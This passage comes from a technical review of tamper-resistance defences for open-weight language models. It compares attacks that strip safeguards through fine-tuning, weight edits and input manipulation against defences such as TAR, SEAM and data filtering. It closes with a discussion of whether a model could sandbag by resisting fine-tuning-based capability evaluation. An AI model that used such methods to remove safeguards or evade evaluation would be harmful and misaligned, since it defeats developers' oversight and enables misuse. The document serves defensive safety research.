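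The gap is small, though, equivalent to the model giving a typical next word a probability of about 15% versus 18%. Zloczower and colleagues measured it on a small batch of texts. If this run used as many harmless as harmful examples, as their main tests did, the joint attack also took twice as many steps per pass. It still needed little computing time. The median joint run took about 67 minutes on one processor, compared with 26 minutes for the attacks that the defences' developers had published.

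Zloczower and colleagues reran those published attacks on a common dataset. They reasoned that if a defence withstands its own developers' attack but fails against the joint attack, the change in attack must have caused the failure. The table shows how many percentage points each developer's own attack added to the share of harmful replies, averaged over three seeds.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
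|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 2.9 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Vaccine | −0.2 | 2.5 | 63.6 |
| Booster | 15.7 | 10.2 | 34.0 |
| VAA | 56.5 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| SDD | 57.0 | 68.9 | 78.5 |

VAA and SDD failed against unadapted attacks, as did Vaccine on Llama-3.1. These failures are evidence that the defences are weak or transfer poorly to new data, but not that an adaptive attack was necessary. Only CTRAP, and Vaccine on the other two models, clearly withstood the unadapted attacks. The attack published with CTRAP was mild, using 500 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

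The NPO-SAM result is the hardest to interpret. Its developers' attack raised the share of harmful replies by 67.5 points, but it also raised the average score on four general tests by 25 points and the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, by 47 points. The released model must have been badly damaged, and some of the increase in harmful replies probably came from the model recovering its ability to write. The safeguard was also meant to suppress knowledge of biology, whereas the test measured compliance with harmful requests in general.

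In the later version of the paper, training on harmful examples alone at the highest learning rate raised the harmfulness of Zephyr defended with CTRAP from 0.028 to 0.521 on the StrongREJECT scale, but lowered its general-ability score from 0.574 to 0.501. On Qwen3-8B defended with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. The joint attack, which also trains on harmless text, might have preserved more of the ability, but the later version deliberately varies only the length of the attack.

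### Protection that holds only nearby

Zloczower and colleagues' explanation for these results is that each defence protects the model only near the released weights or along the short attack that its developers simulated. Nothing enforces the protection once further training has moved the weights elsewhere.

Evidence from TAR's developers fits this account. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, because of the software error that overrode their random seeds, the attacks in their first tests had presented texts in orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting the error, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. In every run, the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for about 500 steps, and then the runs diverged. TAR's training simulated attacks of 64 steps, so at that learning rate the protection lasted about eight times as long as the simulated attacks before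 becoming unreliable.

But locality by itself doesn't distinguish masking from genuine resistance, since enough training undoes any safeguard in the weights. The claim counts against TAR only when combined with the learning-rate sweeps, in which one version of TAR regained the restricted capability in about 66 steps at the best settings.

Zloczower and colleagues show experimentally that resistance erodes, but their explanation is mostly a hypothesis. In the later version of their paper, they suggest that a flat region of harmful loss around the released weights may be the cause, though they haven't established this for every anchoring method. They also note that TAR's refusal training doesn't necessarily flatten the harmful loss.

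They want developers to test new defences against attackers who adapt. The joint objective tests both strategies, because neither a stalled attack nor a ruined model satisfies it. They later advise measuring harmfulness and ability as the attack lengthens, and running the same recipe on an undefended model. The joint objective gives the attacker a reason to preserve ability, and the comparison with an undefended model shows how much the defence has added.

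### What surviving an adaptive attack would prove

If a future version of TAR withstood the joint attack, that would be encouraging, but one more failed attack wouldn't establish genuine resistance. The result would also depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of harmless texts, as it does for ordinary attacks. The joint attack is also only weakly adaptive, because Zloczower and colleagues designed it around two broad strategies and ran it with the same settings on every defence, whereas most of the attacks that broke the image defences were built for one defence at a time.

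Who designed an attack, and when, also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues write that they chose many of their test attacks early and added others when they found ones that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a method, but it makes the final list a poor sample of what an outsider would try, because the developers had been working against those attacks. The patch for the attack that mixes harmless and hazardous texts showed that TAR can learn to withstand an attack its developers know about, but this is little evidence that it would withstand a new one.

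Developers have begun to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence that trains against stronger simulated attacks, and tests it on four categories of adaptive attack, including changed fine-tuning settings and changed losses. Its developers consider attackers who know about PATCHER in advance, which most earlier papers did not do. They also suggest that general instruction data may interfere with PATCHER's safeguards more than mathematics data does, because it more closely resembles harmful training data. Zloczower and colleagues' joint attack uses general instruction data, so it might be a harder test than an attack that mixes in mathematics data.

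A defence's survival would be much better evidence of resistance if people outside the project designed the attacks after the developers had fixed the weights, and if the same attacks worked quickly on a control model. If several independent attacks failed under these conditions, it would be unlikely that an easy attack remained, but the results would support resistance only up to the amount of computation those attacks used.

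### Attacks that train nothing

An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kevin Kuo, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav tested two well-known attacks that use no gradient-based training. One edits the model's weights directly and the other changes only the input. They tried both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without extra protection and on copies protected with TAR and with SEAM, a self-destruction defence. For each of three sets of harmful requests, the figures show the percentage that the model answered, as judged by a classifier.

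| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Input attack | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

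Kuo and colleagues summarise their results, across several models, as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. This summary is fair for SEAM, which stops almost none of the weight edits on the 8-billion-weight model. It is less accurate for TAR, because the TAR model already answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, and the weight edit raised this by only four percentage points.

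The TAR figures are also less certain than the others. A second set of results, which should describe the same attack, gives 68% instead of 62% on AdvBench and 77% instead of 33% on HarmBench. The SEAM figures agree across the two sets.

The scoring method favours the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the weight edit and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful reply, whereas the "no attack" column describes a single model. When they instead chose one version in advance, the SEAM model answered 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests, so that single edit removed most of its refusals. The same test raised the TAR model's rate only from 5% to 6% on BeaverTails and from 4% to 30% on AdvBench. An attacker can easily keep many versions of a model, but the evidence that a single nearby set of weights undoes the safeguard is much stronger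 for SEAM than for TAR.

TAR did better, but part of its apparent safety may be damage to the model. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR model for refusals, using simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps where the original used 64. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the unprotected model and 63.0% for SEAM. The protection also depended on the base model. On a small Gemma model from Google, the weight edit raised TAR's rate from 5% to 76%.

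Another experiment compared the weight edit with fine-tuning on the same 8-billion-parameter models, using a different classifier and held-out BeaverTails requests. The fine-tuning used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After the weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
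| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |

TAR resisted this fine-tuning better than any other defence, but the weight edit still brought it to 83%. The same kind of edit had reached only 26% on BeaverTails in the main tests. Much of the difference must come from the change of classifier and requests, which is a reason to distrust any single figure here.

Athalye and colleagues suspected masking in image defences when, among other signs, an attack without gradients beat one with gradients. The same sign suggests masking here but doesn't prove it, because the fine-tuning was fairly weak and the edit probably had many attempts.

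*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports similar results on three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM with safety built into its pretraining, and a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks through the prompt and through the models' internal representations substantially raised the rate of harmful replies. The abstract gives no figures and TAR was not tested, so the paper supports the general point about such safeguards more than any claim about TAR.

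### Why recovery without training matters

Neither of Kuo and colleagues' attacks trains the model, so it can't have learned its harmful answers from the attacker's texts. The model could already write them, and the safeguard had only kept it from doing so.

For refusals, this is expected, because neither refusal training nor TAR's refusal version tries to remove the knowledge behind the answers. The result is a bigger problem for the claim that the behaviour is hard to restore, because an edited model is another setting of the same weights that fine-tuning could in principle reach, and finding it takes very little computation. If resistance is measured by the least computation a successful attack needs, SEAM's is therefore close to that of the unprotected model, however badly fine-tuning works.

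This evidence doesn't apply to TAR's biology models, because Kuo and colleagues tested only compliance with harmful requests. The nearest equivalent, Qi and colleagues' change of question format, recovered nothing from the second TAR model, so the evidence that its knowledge survived still comes from attacks that involve training.

Tamirisa and colleagues can reply that they never claimed TAR would stop such attacks. They limited their work to fine-tuning and suggest also defending against manipulated inputs in future.

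The reply fully answers the input attack, as far as TAR's claims go. It is a weaker answer to the weight edit, which the TAR paper includes in its definition of tampering but not in its tests. The paper lists the wider range of tampering techniques as a subject for future work.

Even if a defence promises only to resist fine-tuning, fine-tuning results may still overstate the model's resistance. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the easiest attack can recover, and Kuo and colleagues point out that attackers are likely to try attacks without training before fine-tuning because they take so little effort.

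Kuo and colleagues also tried the remedy that TAR's developers favour, adding the known attack to training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the weight edit and trains the model to stay safe after it. Adding ART to TAR on the 8-billion-weight Llama model lowered the rate after the edit from 83% to 67%, and the rate after fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%. On the unprotected Gemma model, ART lowered the rate after the edit from 93% to 49%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11%. They conclude that robust safety for open models will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

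## Whether any known weights resist fine-tuning without masking

The simplest way to keep an attacker from recovering hazardous knowledge is to remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the weights hold little for fine-tuning to uncover. Such a model is also the control that the tests of TAR lacked, because an attacker can raise its test score only by teaching it the missing facts or test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on filtered data, and one of the same design on unfiltered data.

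### Filtering before training

The filter's terms come from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected. Llama-3.3-70B picked out specialist terms from these papers and checked each one for relevance, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller set, richer in science and instructions, used for the last stage of training. The strong filter removes every flagged document from both sets. The weak filter does the same in the main set, but in the smaller one it passes flagged documents to a classifier, which removes only 5.0% of the set.

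The term list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test collection. Only about half of the documents it flagged there were relevant, and the share is probably much lower in ordinary web text, so the strong filter must have removed a lot of harmless material. Removing it did little visible damage. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and even the most demanding version of the filter added less than 1% to the total computation.

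| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 questions that other models can guess from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| Each answer scored separately, without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model is at chance when it can't compare the options. It scores 39.9% on the full benchmark, below the 46% a model could get by always choosing the longest answer, so most of its remaining score may come from test-taking skill and ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had deprived the models of practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous biology removed. Both gained about two points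 on the 868 harder questions, and the gap between them hardly changed.

### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

The attack fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers for two epochs, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The benchmark's makers had used some of these papers to write questions, so the training data contained at least some of the answers. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained LoRA adapters.

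For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues added safeguards to the unfiltered model after training. One was circuit breaking, which turns the model's activations on hazardous texts to right angles from their original directions. The other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker perturbs activations instead of weights. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to train, and because earlier tests had found it easy to undo and damaging to the model. They consider their combined method similar to TAR, but their experiments don't compare filtering with TAR directly.

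The filtered models resisted every attack but one better than the other models did, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over the post-training safeguards. The exception was an attack that disturbs activations without changing the weights. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on the version that scores each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

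This comparison is better controlled than most in the field. The models share an architecture and a training recipe. The attack that failed on the filtered models undid circuit breaking, so its learning rate was high enough to train a model of this kind. However, the attack used only one learning rate, and the results are averages over four runs, which can hide the most successful run.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more, so they don't claim that 10,000 steps is a large budget. They think suitable training texts may be harder to get than computation, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, an attack on a filtered model requires expert work that a count of steps doesn't measure.

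### The same model in 126 steps

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* includes the strongly filtered model in its sweep over learning rates. The model scored 40.8% before the attack and 47.6% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 steps and finished at 61.8%, averaged over three seeds. Those 126 steps are about an eightieth of the number in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and roughly twice what the TAR model needed at the same rate.

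The two experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, with answers |
| Batch size | 16 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Test questions | Harder subset, and answers scored separately | 255 other WMDP-Bio questions, including guessable ones |
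| Target | None fixed | 60% |

The training texts and the target probably explain most of the conflict. The unfiltered model scores 52.8% on the whole benchmark, so an attack that takes the filtered model above 60% must have restored what the filter removed and also taught the model something that the unfiltered one hadn't learned from 550 billion tokens. After 126 steps, the filtered model had seen about 750 short questions, each once. Those questions could hardly contain enough biology for the model to answer another fifth of a different set of questions, unless many of the facts overlap.

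The questions may instead have taught the model how to do well on this benchmark. Three larger models still chose correctly 50 to 55% of the time when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the answer options without the questions, so a score of 60% is not far above what a model can reach without reading the question. General practice with multiple-choice tests wouldn't explain the gain, since 99,000 such documents had added only about two points. Any cues the model learned would have to be specific to WMDP-Bio or to its subject.

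A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues also shows that scores can rise without any new facts. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with deliberate errors and mixed the false versions into the last stage of training, hoping to make the knowledge harder to recover. The filtered models' scores often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that exposure to the subject's vocabulary made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

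Some of the gain at a learning rate of 0.00003 may still have been real biology knowledge, either learned from the questions or left over from documents the filter missed. Testing the attacked model on the questions that score each answer separately, where it started at chance, could show whether it was. Running the same attack on the unfiltered model would also help, since Rosati's team mention that model only to explain that they left the lower learning rates blank because it barely learns below 0.00001.

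### Why 0.00001 failed

The limit of 510 steps probably accounts for part of the difference between the two rates. If the learning rate fell to zero after the warmup, as it usually does in the linear schedule that Rosati's team used, the learning rates of all 510 steps in the slower run add up to about 0.0026. In the faster run, the total was about 0.0028 when the model passed 60%. The slower run may therefore have moved the weights about nine-tenths as far as the faster run had by that point. But it had made only a third of the gain, which suggests either that the score climbs suddenly near the end or that steps at the lower rate were less useful.

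Rosati's team suspect obfuscated gradients. They repeated the attack at a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16, adding up the gradients of ten batches before each update, and the model passed 60% after around 200 steps. Averaging over more questions makes the gradient less noisy, much as averaging did in Athalye and colleagues' attacks on image defences that randomised their inputs. Larger batches had made little difference on most of the post-training defences.

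But the larger batches also meant more data. If each of the 200 steps was one update, the attack processed about 32,000 questions, ten times as many as the failed run. Small batches also make gradients noisy in any model, and this learning rate is at the bottom of the range where even the unfiltered model learns. Masking would be surprising here, because filtering only changes which documents the model reads and never trains it against an attacker. Still, a tester who tried only small batches at 0.00001 would have overstated the model's resistance.

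Both results are probably correct for what each experiment measured. If resistance is defined as the computation needed to reach a set score, the filtered model's resistance is at most 126 small steps for a score of 60% on WMDP-Bio. For answering questions without seeing the options, no published attack gives a similarly low limit, and the only long attack used one learning rate. Answering without the options is a better proxy for hazardous knowledge, so the result with the biology papers is more relevant to misuse, but it still needs its own learning-rate sweep.

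### Absent knowledge and hidden knowledge

Knowledge is hidden if weights that express it are close to the released ones and the attacker doesn't have to supply the facts. Fine-tuning then only has to change how the model uses what it already contains, and almost any related text may be enough. If the attacker's texts have to supply the facts, the knowledge is absent, and relearning it takes about as much training as learning it did, or as much as a similar model never trained on the subject would need.

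Training on harmless text affects the two cases differently. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their long attack on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, it quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues had restored most of the second TAR model's score with biology passages chosen to be harmless. By this test, the knowledge was hidden in the TAR and circuit-breaking models and absent from the filtered ones.

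Another test is to change the weights without changing the model's answers, and then attack again. Rosati's team did this with a mild version of SpecDef, multiplying the largest singular values in 20 layers by ten. Seven defended Llama models had failed to reach 60% within 510 steps, apparently at the lowest learning rate. After the change, six of them reached it in 23 to 196 steps on average. The seventh, TAR, had an average final score of 51%, and at least one run wrecked the model. The undefended model also reached 60% faster, in 20 steps instead of 100. Since the change adds no biology knowledge, the earlier failures reflect the optimizer more than what the models knew. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on a filtered model.

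Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract with its question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. An attacker who has the right papers may therefore not need to fine-tune a model protected only by filtering, although O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can look the information up gains less from the model.

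A safeguard on knowledge can require at most about as much fine-tuning as teaching the subject from scratch, and that amount probably depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72%. A more capable filtered model would know more of the surrounding biology and might learn the missing part from papers much faster. They leave the effect of scale to future work, so for now the 10,000-step result is evidence about only one fairly weak model.

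### Getting to ignorance after training

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who already has a model. Distillation may get around this by training a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the existing model, the teacher. Since the student starts from fresh weights and learns only from those outputs, it should mostly not acquire knowledge that the teacher has but doesn't express. Lee and colleagues (2025), as described by O'Brien and colleagues, combined distillation with filtered data and found a similarly robust loss of capability. They tested this only at small scale, with students of at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps.

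If this result holds for larger models, distillation would remove knowledge that the original weights only hid, because those weights are discarded. The developer would have to train a new network, which takes far more computation than ordinary safety training. One training run for O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

Neither approach is likely to work as well for behaviour such as complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-weight chat models from Maini and colleagues (2025), one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples for about 1,200 steps. The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant on average, and they were much easier to manipulate with a series of example answers in the prompt.

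O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. This seems right, at least for these results. A few examples are enough to teach a model to comply, so a filter has little to remove. However, the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending the result to large ones.

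### Do resistant weights exist?

TAR was meant to find weights that resist fine-tuning while the knowledge or behaviour is still within reach. The LessWrong post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* discusses what TAR's failure implies about whether such weights exist. It considers a developer who measures a model's dangerous abilities before release and worries that the model is deliberately underperforming. The developer uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on questions with known answers, then treats the resulting score as an upper limit on its ability. The score is not a valid upper limit if the model has somehow arranged its own weights so that the fine-tuning doesn't work.

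Nobody has observed a model that resists fine-tuning without masking, so the post discusses TAR and gives two possible explanations for its failure. Weights that resist fine-tuning may not exist, or they may exist but TAR can't find them.

#### The claim that none exist

Unlimited training can overwrite any weights, so the useful claim is that no weights genuinely resist a substantial amount of fine-tuning. Proving this would require an argument that covers every possible set of weights, and the post describes a proof as unlikely.

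Rosati's team came closest to such a proof with their theorem on undoing high curvature, but it covers only one way of slowing an optimizer.

The filtered models are some evidence against the claim for knowledge that a model lacks. They resisted 10,000 steps of a reasonable attack that undid other safeguards on the same architecture. But they learn other subjects normally, and nothing in their weights counteracts the attack. They therefore don't show whether weights can hold knowledge and also keep fine-tuning from bringing it out, which is the concern with a model that protects itself.

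No language model is known to have weights that resist fine-tuning without masking. In the known cases of resistance, a different optimizer, a gentler start to training or a change of coordinates overcomes the obstacle. In theory, a network might store facts in encrypted form and decode them only when the prompt contains a secret key. An attacker without the key would have little choice but to teach the facts again. It is unclear whether ordinary training could produce such a network.

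One commenter on the post cites a conjecture that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like Bayesian learning, in which suitable counterevidence can reverse any change that evidence made. On that view, weights that permanently resist training would be hard to produce, though the commenter says this is some way from a proof. Another commenter doubts that training is reversible in practice, and asks what loss would make a network unlearn modular addition once it has found the general rule. This commenter expects a model to have a better chance of resisting training during reinforcement learning, where its own choices affect what it is trained on. These remarks are conjectures, and they concern changing what a model does more than recovering what it knows.

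#### The claim that TAR can't find them

For knowledge, weights that resist fine-tuning almost certainly exist, at least for the architecture O'Brien and colleagues used. Their filtered and unfiltered models share that architecture, so a method that started from the unfiltered weights could in principle reach the filtered ones. Circuit breaking started from the unfiltered weights, but its changes were much easier to undo. The difficulty is reaching resistant weights without repeating most of the training.

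TAR's search was also narrow, and widening it seems to help. Its developers got better results by adding the mixed attack and simulating longer attacks. The version of Booster that Hossain and colleagues tuned against a weak attack also resisted that attack.

All of these gains came from preparing for a particular kind of attack, and none carried over to much stronger attacks. A larger search might keep extending the protected region until an attack requires a lot of training. Or it might reach a limit, because bringing out knowledge the model already has takes little information. Existing experiments don't distinguish these possibilities because they have mostly compared different defences rather than the same defence with very different amounts of training.

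#### From TAR to a model's own efforts

The post concludes that a model would have even more trouble making itself resistant than TAR's developers had making one resistant. That conclusion does not depend on which of the two explanations is right.

This is a good argument that today's models are unlikely to do it, but it depends on TAR being a serious attempt. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* counts meta-learning as a major advantage for developers, but concedes that a model with goals of its own might emerge earlier in training, whereas TAR acts only at the end. The post mentions Deep Ignorance as a much longer intervention during pretraining, but rightly adds that filtering data isn't a way to create a model with such goals. A model must have an ability to hide it, so the success of filtering doesn't make this kind of hiding more plausible.

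The sweeps strengthen the post's premise, since one version of TAR needed only about 66 steps at its best settings. They also complicate the developer's test, because fine-tuning gives an upper limit on a model's ability only if the developer has chosen settings that work, and trying a single learning rate can't establish that.

Experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour, support the same caution. The models behaved well on some prompts and badly on others, and researchers trained them further only on prompts where they already behaved well. At a high learning rate, this often removed the bad behaviour from the other prompts too. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, it often did not, even when the researchers ran at least six times as many steps as a proportional increase would require. In some settings, 50 times as many were still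 not enough.

Nobody had trained these models to resist fine-tuning, so a behaviour can survive long training at a standard learning rate without any special property of the weights. A tester who saw this in a TAR model might mistake it for resistance. The high learning rates often damaged general ability as well, but training on a few ordinary examples, sometimes as few as 40, usually restored most of it. A tester who counts every damaged model as a successful defence would miss this recovery.
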